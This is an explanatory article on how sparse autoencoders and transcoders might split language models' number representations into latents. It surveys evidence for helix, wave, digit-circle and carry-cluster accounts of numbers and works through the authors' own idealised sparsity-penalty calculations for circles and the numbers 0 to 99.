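# How sparse autoencoders and transcoders decompose number representations in language models

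## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders do

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. They are meant to rewrite that activity, a long list of values that look uninterpretable, as a sum of a few parts that a person may be able to name. Each part is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). A useful latent responds to one recognisable thing. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that fires mostly on Arabic script and another that fires on DNA sequences.

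Numbers are a harder case than Arabic script because they resemble one another in several ways at once. The number 47 sits between 46 and 48, but it also shares its last digit with 7 and 107. There is fairly good evidence that language models store a number as a point on a curve whose shape reflects both kinds of resemblance. A sparse autoencoder trained on such a model's vectors might learn a handful of latents that act as coordinates for every number. Or it might learn a latent for numbers that end in 7, one for numbers between 40 and 50, or one that fires only on 47.

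Most of these outcomes have already been observed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found latents for each operand's final digit, exact value and rough magnitude. The table of examples in *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), includes a latent for two-digit numbers in the 10–20 range. It is much less clear how much of this division into digits, ranges and single numbers comes from the model and how much the method imposes.

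### The vectors inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, such as a word, part of a word or a run of digits. It turns each token into a vector, which has 4,096 values in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The values after the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

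Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which look like this in simplified notation:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $h$ indexes the attention heads. Each component adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. An "activation vector" contains the values at any one place in the model on one token, such as the residual stream after some layer or the neurons of an MLP.

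Researchers mostly cannot read concepts off single neurons, because most neurons do not have one clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space and allowing some overlap between directions. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time, and sparse methods use this condition to try to separate the concepts.

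### How tokenizers split numbers

Whether a model has a single vector for 47 depends on whether its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats 47 as one token. PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did too, according to Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024). Older vocabularies are less regular. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J has single tokens for 0 to 361 and Pythia-6.9B for 0 to 557, compared with 0 to 999 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers below 1,000, with gaps, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026).

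A tokenizer whose number tokens have at most three digits splits longer numbers into several tokens. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. A digit's place value therefore depends on how many digits come after its token.

When 47 is a single token, one vector can represent the whole number from the first layer on. When it is split into two tokens, the 4 and the 7 start in separate vectors, and attention has to move information about the 4 to the 7's position before one vector can represent 47. In a model with single-digit tokens, a latent that fires on every number ending in 7 may therefore only detect the token "7". But in a model with whole-number tokens, the same latent reflects something the model learned, because the tokenizer doesn't encode what 47 and 107 have in common.

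A model can process digits separately even when it reads a whole number as one token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied models that read 347 as one token and found separate groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds. When they ran 347 + 231 but swapped in the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512, only the last digit of the answer changed, from 578 to 573. On Llama 3 8B, the answer with the intended units digit swap was the top result in 51% of addition trials, so the separation is only partial. They found similar digit-by-digit pathways in Gemma 2 9B, which reads each digit as its own token.

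An experiment in *Convergent Evolution*, however, suggests that the tokenizer can affect the shape of the number code as well as its location. It compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. When numbers were split into three-digit chunks, a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to read off one property) could recover remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from the model's learned vectors. The probe recovered none of these remainders when most numbers were stored as single six-digit tokens.

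### The sparse autoencoder

Take an activation vector $x$ with $D$ entries. A sparse autoencoder has $F$ latents, usually many more than $D$, and computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is the notation of He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 such networks for Llama 3.1 8B.

The first equation is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, the latent's encoder direction. Multiplying that row by $x$ measures how far $x$ points the same way, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. What remains is $f_i(x)$, the activation of latent $i$. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction $d_i$, and the network adds up these columns in proportion to the activations:

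$$x \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The set of directions $d_i$ is the dictionary. Since $f_i(x)$ is never negative, a latent can add more or less of its fixed direction to the sum but cannot subtract it.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' activations and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a network with $2D$ latents could copy $x$ perfectly by giving each entry one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones, which would reveal nothing new about $x$. The network could also lower the penalty without changing its output by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so the columns are commonly held at length one.

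A TopK autoencoder gets sparsity without an L1 penalty by keeping the $K$ largest activations on each token and setting the others to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold $\theta$, leaves activations above $\theta$ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. He et al. train with TopK and then switch to a threshold chosen so that $K$ latents are active per token on average, rather than exactly $K$ on every token. They switch because under TopK a latent can be set to zero merely because others are more strongly active on the same token.

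### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same equations and a different target. Its input $x$ is what enters an MLP layer, and its output $\text{TC}(x)$ should match what the MLP layer produces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i(x)|$$

where $z_i(x)$ is again the activation of latent $i$. An autoencoder latent describes a state of the model. A transcoder latent describes a step of computation: the encoder direction is the pattern that triggers the step, and the decoder direction is what the step writes back.

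Transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent feeds another. Dunefsky and colleagues show that an earlier transcoder latent's direct contribution to a later one on the same token is its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. This number depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed number between their latents, because the nonlinear neurons between them respond differently to different inputs. Transcoder latents do not seem much harder to interpret than autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison on the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents.

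Ameisen and colleagues extend the idea across the depth of the model. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder for that layer and for each later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the activations of the latents at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'} x^{\ell'})$$

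The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers, plus a penalty of the form $\lambda \sum \tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i)$, where $c$ is a constant and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the combined length of the latent's decoders. Because tanh levels off, the penalty barely increases when a strongly active latent becomes more active. It therefore comes closer to counting active latents than the L1 penalty does.

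A cross-layer transcoder can simplify the diagram of a model's computation, because one latent can stand for work that the model spreads over several layers, but the result may be too simple. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The LessWrong post *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a toy model with a known multi-step circuit, which the transcoder represented as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. The post argues that common sparsity penalties favour this substitution. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary, but a cross-layer transcoder's account of how a model adds two numbers is still best read as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on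 the model itself.

### Width, L0 and reconstruction error

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, $F$ above. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, He and colleagues used about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, and the largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. L0 is the number of latents active on one token, usually reported as an average. It is much smaller than the width. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active latents per token.

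Reconstruction error is the difference between the original vector $x$ and the sum $\hat{x}$. He et al. express it as explained variance, $1 - \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 / \|x\|^2$, and also measure how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. Both scores are normally averaged over ordinary text, where numbers are a small share of the tokens, so a dictionary could score well and still reconstruct numbers badly.

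At a given width, a lower L0 generally means a larger error. A wider dictionary can lessen this tradeoff because it has room for more specialised latents. The sparsity penalty applies only to latents that are active on the current token, so a latent reserved for the number 47 adds nothing to the loss on almost all text, where it is inactive.

### One concept, one direction

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders rest on the assumption that models store concepts as directions, where a feature's direction indicates which concept is present and the length along that direction gives its strength (He et al.). In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that people often conflate, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if combining them means adding their vectors and a stronger feature is the same vector scaled up. Olah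 thinks linearity matters more, and that most interpretability work could still hold if features were not one-dimensional.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. They consider the strong form refuted by counterexamples, including the numbers in two-digit addition and the circles for weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues (2024) describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They find the weak form hard to refute, and it is what people usually have in mind when they justify a sparse autoencoder.

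"Arabic script" fits the assumption well enough, since a text can be more or less Arabic, but it is unclear what the intensity of 47 would be. If a model had a single direction for numerical size and placed 47 at length 47, comparing two numbers would be easy, but no linear probe could tell odd from even, because any weighted sum rises or falls steadily along a line while odd and even alternate. If every number instead had its own unrelated direction, odd and even would be easy to separate, but 47 would be no nearer to 48 than to 912. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a combination of a line for size and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

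When numbers are represented on a circle, going from 47 to 48 rotates the vector rather than lengthening it. A single latent cannot capture this rotation because its decoder direction is fixed. Olah explains that each point on such a shape defines a ray that behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many of these rays and none is special. A dictionary can include only finitely many of them.

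Such a shape is called a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional surface or line on which the activation vectors for a varying quantity appear to lie. Olah suggests testing for continuity. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a true manifold over a set of separate features that happen to form a ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied this sort of test to the weekday circle and found evidence against a continuous manifold. Moving the vector around the circle changed the model's behaviour in steps, with seven stable regions, one for each day, and neither times of day nor natural text produced vectors in the gaps. The paper tested weekdays, not numbers, but whole numbers are also discrete. If a model represents 47 as a separate state, then a latent for 47 alone is an accurate description and not a fragment of something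 larger.

The basic tool for telling these cases apart is the tuning curve, a plot of a latent's activation against the value of the number. Of the four candidates for 47, a coordinate would show a ramp or a smooth wave across the whole range, "ends in 7" would spike at every tenth number, "between 40 and 50" would show a single hump, and "47" would show a single spike.

A tuning curve shows when a latent fires, but not whether the model uses the information. Researchers test this with ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through their model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the Arabic-script latent's contribution from the activation vector, and then ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Ablation results are harder to interpret for numbers. If a "47" latent and an "ends in 7" latent are both active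 on the same token, removing either one leaves some information about the number in place, so a small effect may only mean that the other latent carried enough of it.

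## How language models represent numbers

Judging a dictionary of number latents requires an independent account of what the model stores about a number. The most developed account is the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers describe number vectors as a set of waves, a single line for value, one circle per digit, or clusters around the digit the model is about to write. These descriptions overlap much of the time, but they do not all imply the same latents.

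### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J the numbers 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. For 0 to 99, the direction along which the vectors vary most (the first principal component) rises almost in a straight line with the number. A Fourier transform, which splits a varying quantity into repeating waves, also picked out strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a wave of period 100, partly because it was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their formula for the vector of a number $a$ is

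$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

$B(a)$ lists nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. Each column of the matrix $C$ is the direction of one coordinate in the residual stream. A line with a single circle would give an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses that simpler shape for a model's count of the characters in a line of text.

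The coordinates of three numbers show what the formula implies:

| Coordinate | 17 | 27 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| Period 2 (cos, sin) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 (cos, sin) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Period 10 (cos, sin) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 (cos, sin) | (0.48, 0.88) | (−0.13, 0.99) | (0.43, 0.90) |

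The numbers 17 and 27 have the same coordinates for periods 2, 5 and 10. They differ only on the line and on the circle of period 100, where they are 36° apart. The numbers 17 and 18 are close together on the line and on the circle of period 100, but they have opposite parity and are 72° apart on the circle of period 5.

The code is somewhat redundant. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the "circle" for odd and even is just two points on a line, and only eight of the nine coordinates vary. A number's parity and its remainder on division by 5 together determine its last digit, so the circle of period 10 adds no information, but it does arrange the digits differently. On that circle, 7 is next to 8 and opposite 2, whereas 7 and 2 coincide on the circle of period 5.

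The columns of $C$ are mostly at right angles to one another, so a method could in principle recover the circles separately. The exception is the sine of period 100, which overlaps with the line, so a latent for size would probably also pick up some of the largest circle.

### Testing the helix

A curve can fit a model's vectors well even if the model never uses what the curve describes. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for this with activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They ran a prompt $a + b$ and saved the vector on the token $a$. They then ran $a' + b$, with a different first number, replaced the vector on $a'$ with the nine-coordinate fit of the saved vector, and measured how much the score (logit) of the original answer rose. Information the fit left out was therefore unavailable for the addition.

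Both numbers ranged from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of these problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The patching used only problems that the model could solve. For addition and five other tasks in GPT-J, the table gives each method's rise in score at its best layer, as a share of the rise from the whole saved vector. On $a \bmod 2$ the whole vector raised the score by only 0.98, compared with at least 5.48 on the other tasks, so small differences in that row mean little. "PCA" keeps the nine directions along which the vectors vary most, and "polynomial" uses the powers of $a$ up to the ninth.

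| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, without remainder | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix recovers most of the whole vector's effect on addition, and clearly more than PCA does with the same number of directions. Most of this comes from the circles, since dropping the line makes little difference. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the rest. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's residual stream hurt addition roughly as much as removing the whole vector. The patching results were similar in Pythia and Llama.

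The helix did worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. On division, even the polynomial matched the helix. To solve the equation, the model only has to copy $a$, yet neither the helix nor PCA recovered much more than 70% of the effect. Something outside these nine directions seems to help identify the number. Each number may also have a direction of its own, in which case some number-specific latents would describe the model accurately.

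There are two further limits. The first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of the space. The helix may also not be a continuous curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a version with only the period of 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, and found that 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell roughly where the curve predicts. This shows that the numbers are in order, but not what GPT-J would do with a vector halfway between 93 and 94. Tests of such intermediate vectors for the weekdays found seven separate states.

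### Adding with the helix

Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Both 17 and 27 sit at 252° on the circle of period 10, so their angles add up to 504°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the position of 4, which is the last digit of 44. On the circle of period 100, 61.2° and 97.2° add up to 158.4°, the position of 44. This procedure needs no carrying, because each circle represents only the remainder after division by its period. The line is still useful for sums of 100 or more, since 14 and 114 share a position on all four circles.

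Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers that do modular addition. In GPT-J, the tokens $a$ and $b$ each start with their own helix. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a + b$, and MLP layers 19 to 27, along with a few more heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

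The evidence for the start and end of this process is good. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for $a + b$ described the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried the helices of $a$ and $b$. GPT-J could solve 80% of the prompts with all but about 1% of its MLP neurons fixed at their average activity. The inputs to the remaining neurons rise and fall with $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

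The step in the middle is missing. Rotating one angle by another requires products, as in

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses identities like this one, but they could not isolate the computation. A transcoder trained on MLP layers 14 to 18 would have to describe that computation. We know from the helix what goes in and what comes out, but not whether the latents in between should look like waves, ranges or particular pairs of digits.

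Llama 3.1 8B may also add differently from the other two models. The helix for $a + b$ had a weaker effect in Llama, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to its different type of MLP. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 addition neurons in Llama that group by period.

### The earlier account in terms of waves

Earlier work had found the periods in the helix. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it then did with 99.74% accuracy. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, both in the vectors for number tokens and in the scores that each layer contributes to the possible answers. The period of 2.5 is consistent with the helix because, on whole numbers, a wave with that period repeats every 5, so it takes the same value at 2, 7 and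 12. It can make remainders on division by 5 easier to tell apart, but it doesn't separate any numbers that the period of 5 doesn't already separate.

In this account, slow waves give the approximate answer and fast waves determine the exact number. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out one kind at a time. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the slow waves and to 27.1% without the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less). Removing slow waves from the MLP layers made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, usually with the right last digit, while removing fast waves from the attention layers made it miss by less than 6.

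The two accounts agree on how the models represent numbers but not on which layers do the computation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders mostly to attention. Filtering fast waves out of the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4%, while filtering them out of the MLP layers left it at 98.1%. In GPT-J, MLP layers seem to build the answer's helix, including the remainders. The models and training differ, so both accounts may be right. A transcoder replaces only MLP layers, so in a model like the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL it could miss much of the last-digit calculation.

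Waves in a spectrum are also weak evidence by themselves. *Convergent Evolution* finds them even in classical word embeddings, which come from much simpler models. Altering the training data, for example by removing the contexts in which numbers appear together, made probes for remainders worse, but the waves remained. The main evidence therefore comes from the filtering and patching experiments.

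### A single direction for value

A simpler hypothesis is that models represent a number's size along one direction. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) trained linear probes on two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, using addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes predicted the logarithm of the number, and their predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. More flexible probes had no clear advantage.

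However, the probes were imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions came within 1% of the number. Zhu and colleagues also shifted Mistral-7B's activations along the probe's direction, which made the answer larger in 73% of cases at the best layers. They counted any larger answer as a success, so this result shows that the direction affects the answer's size but provides little evidence about exact values.

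A line probably could not support exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. When they added numbers by adding positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Tiny errors in position are enough to turn 44 into 45. Periodic probes have also done better than linear ones, on number tokens in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) and on the results of three-digit arithmetic in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). OLMo 2 32B, one of the models in the first of these two papers, shows little sign of a periodic pattern, but *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports one across the layers of six models.

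A linear probe can recover a number's value even when the representation has no separate line for it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that a weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a steadily rising value. The value direction is therefore compatible with the helix, either as its line or as a mixture of its slower circles. In a sparse autoencoder, a separate line could produce a latent whose activation rises steadily with the number, while slow circles alone would more naturally produce latents whose activation rises and then falls over a broad range of numbers.

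### One circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When the correct answer was 833, it was more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. If the model stored only a slightly noisy value, its errors should instead cluster just above and below the correct answer.

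A separate trained probe for each digit projects the model's vector onto a circle with ten positions and reads the digit from the angle. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from 3 onwards. Accuracy for most other bases stayed below 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better, and a single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The base-10 result is more surprising in Llama, because only Mistral splits numbers into single-digit tokens.

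The causal evidence is weaker. Levy and Geva flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 into 325, for example, and asked Llama for the number plus zero. Llama gave the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, though about half the results were close to it. An equivalent change along a linear value direction worked less than 1% of the time, so the circles matter. But Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other, redundant ways.

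This account and the helix both represent the last digit on a circle of period 10, but they differ on the tens digit. In the helix, each number is 3.6° further around the circle of period 100 than the one before, so 39 and 40 are close together. On a circle that encodes only the tens digit, all the numbers from 30 to 39 share one point, and 40 is 36° away.

These two accounts are hard to distinguish with probes. Suppose we rotate the smooth circle so that the middle of each group of ten lines up with its digit's mark. Every number is then within 16.2° of the right mark, and the marks are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest mark always gives the correct tens digit. We should therefore expect high probe accuracy under either account. The digit-by-digit neuron groups that Baeumel and colleagues found are better evidence for the digit account, though the groups were only partly separated.

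### Digits and carries just before the answer

The accounts so far mostly describe numbers that the model has read. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors in Qwen3-4B's final layer just before it wrote each digit of an answer. The model, which uses one token per digit, was adding three ten-digit numbers.

Each digit of the answer depends on the sum of the digits in its column and the carry from the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so 1 carries over and the tens digit of the answer is 5. Wen and colleagues found that the vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write. Each cluster divides into smaller ones for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Vectors with the same column sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 14, the path runs from 4 with no carry,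 through 5 with a carry of 1, to 6 with a carry of 2.

Position along the path appears to be continuous. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, which for the column at position $p$ is

$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \frac{r_{p+3}}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_{p+1}$ is the sum of the next column to the right, and so on. The true carry is this value rounded down. For the hundreds column of the example, it is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the model estimates the potential with a little noise and then rounds down, it should make most mistakes when the potential is near a whole number. Its off-by-one errors did follow this pattern, and a noise level of about 0.05 fitted them with an $R^2$ of 0.80. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT.

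This is the most convincing evidence, because the potential comes from the problem and not from the model's vectors. The ten clusters are less informative because the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so any model that writes digits has to separate its states by digit there. Wen and colleagues also changed the output by pushing a vector from the "4" cluster towards the "5" cluster, but doing this in the final layer should make the model write 5 whether or not the carry account is correct.

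The ten clusters form a chain with 0 and 9 far apart, which Wen and colleagues contrast with a clock face. This does not refute the helix, which describes a different kind of model at an earlier stage. A model could add with circles and then lay out the possible digits in a row. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained to multiply, whose carry values lie on a ring instead of a chain.

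### Which latents would separate these accounts

Finding a latent for numbers ending in 7 would do little to distinguish between the helix, the waves and the digit circles, because all three contain the period-10 circle that this latent needs. Its encoder could project a vector onto the direction of 7 on that circle, which gives 1 for numbers ending in 7, 0.81 for those ending in 6 or 8, and less for all others. After adding a bias of −0.9, only numbers ending in 7 would have a positive value.

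The tens digit is more informative. A latent that is equally active on every number from 40 to 49 and inactive on 39 and 50 would be evidence for separate digit circles. The smooth circle of period 100 would more naturally produce activation that peaks in the middle of a range and fades at both ends, and the range need not start at a multiple of ten. Thresholds can cut off the fading ends, so the activation levels inside the range are better evidence than its edges.

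Another test is whether a latent centred on 9 also fires on 0. If the digits lie on a circle, the latent should fire on both 8 and 0, given a low enough threshold. If they lie on a chain, as in Qwen3-4B's final layer, it should fire on 8 but not on 0. If Wen and colleagues' account is right, there should also be latents that no code for a single number would contain, such as one that is active when the model is about to write a 5 that came from a 4 and a carry. Researchers would have to plot such a latent's activation against the column sum and the carry to identify it, because a tuning curve over the written digit alone would make it look like an unreliable detector of 5s.

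## Why a sparsity penalty divides a curve among many latents

Latents that are inactive on a token add nothing to the sparsity penalty, so a hundred latents that each fire on one number can have a lower penalty than fifteen that fire in combination. Sparse training therefore does not favour a dictionary made of the helix's own coordinates, even though that dictionary would be small, since eight coordinates fix the position of every number below 100.

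The figures below give the size of this effect for a single circle and for the numbers 0 to 99. We calculated them for idealised circles rather than measuring them on a trained network or taking them from a published paper.

### Covering one circle

On a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the point at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A latent cannot subtract its direction, so each axis needs two latents, one for the positive half and one for the negative half. These four half-axis latents rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. They are the closest an ordinary sparse autoencoder comes to a pair of coordinates.

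If latents point in both directions along the two axes, the L1 penalty for rebuilding a point at angle $\theta$ on the unit circle is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27 over the circle (before multiplying by $\lambda$). A single latent pointing at that point would need an activation of only 1. In general, if the decoder directions have length one, the activations on a token must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and they reach this minimum only when all the active latents point the same way. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when every point has its own latent. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors this arrangement, because each point then needs one latent instead of two.

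The period-10 circle has only ten occupied points, one for each units digit. Ten latents, each aligned with one of those points, can reconstruct every point exactly with one latent active at a time. This is sparser than using the half-axis latents and just as accurate, but it requires six more latents.

A continuous circle is different. If $N$ latents are equally spaced and only one may be active, a point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent is best approximated by an activation of $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Averaged over the circle, the error is

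$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

If two neighbouring latents may be active, they can rebuild every point exactly, and the L1 penalty averages $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$.

| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error, one active | Mean L1 penalty, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.273 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.055 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.034 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.006 |

Adding latents always helps, but the gain shrinks quickly. For large $N$, the error with one active latent and the amount by which the L1 penalty exceeds 1 are both close to $\pi^2/(3N^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts both by about three quarters.

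### Three dictionaries for the numbers 0 to 99

The full helix combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A half-axis dictionary needs one latent for the line, if the line starts at zero, and two for the period-2 circle, which has only two points. The other three circles need four each, for a total of 15. Up to eight latents are active on one number: one for the line, one for the period-2 circle and two for each of the other circles.

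A digit dictionary has ten latents for the tens digit and ten for the units digit, and each number activates one of each. The units digit determines the position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so a single units latent can write all three positions. The two active latents can also write the position on the line by adding their parts, just as 47 is 40 plus 7. The dictionary is inexact only on the circle of period 100. The tens latent for 40 to 49 writes the average position of those ten numbers on this circle, and the units latents cannot correct it, because numbers sharing a units digit are spread evenly around the circle and their average position is zero. The dictionary therefore places 41 and 48 at the same point on the circle and misses 3.2% of the circle's variance.

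The simplest dictionary has one latent per number. The table compares all three. Its L1 column leaves out the line and assumes that every circle has radius 1.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on one number | Mean L1 penalty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-axis coordinates | 15 | up to 8 | 4.80 | nothing |
| Tens and units digits | 20 | 2 | 2.72 | 3.2% of the period-100 circle |
| One latent per number | 100 | 1 | 2.00 | nothing |

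The sparsest dictionary, which has one latent for each number, is also the largest. The difference in size becomes much greater for numbers up to 999, where a single-number dictionary needs 1,000 latents and a digit dictionary needs 30. A digit dictionary looks like a good compromise when width is limited, because it is nearly as sparse as a single-number dictionary and nearly as small as one made of coordinates.

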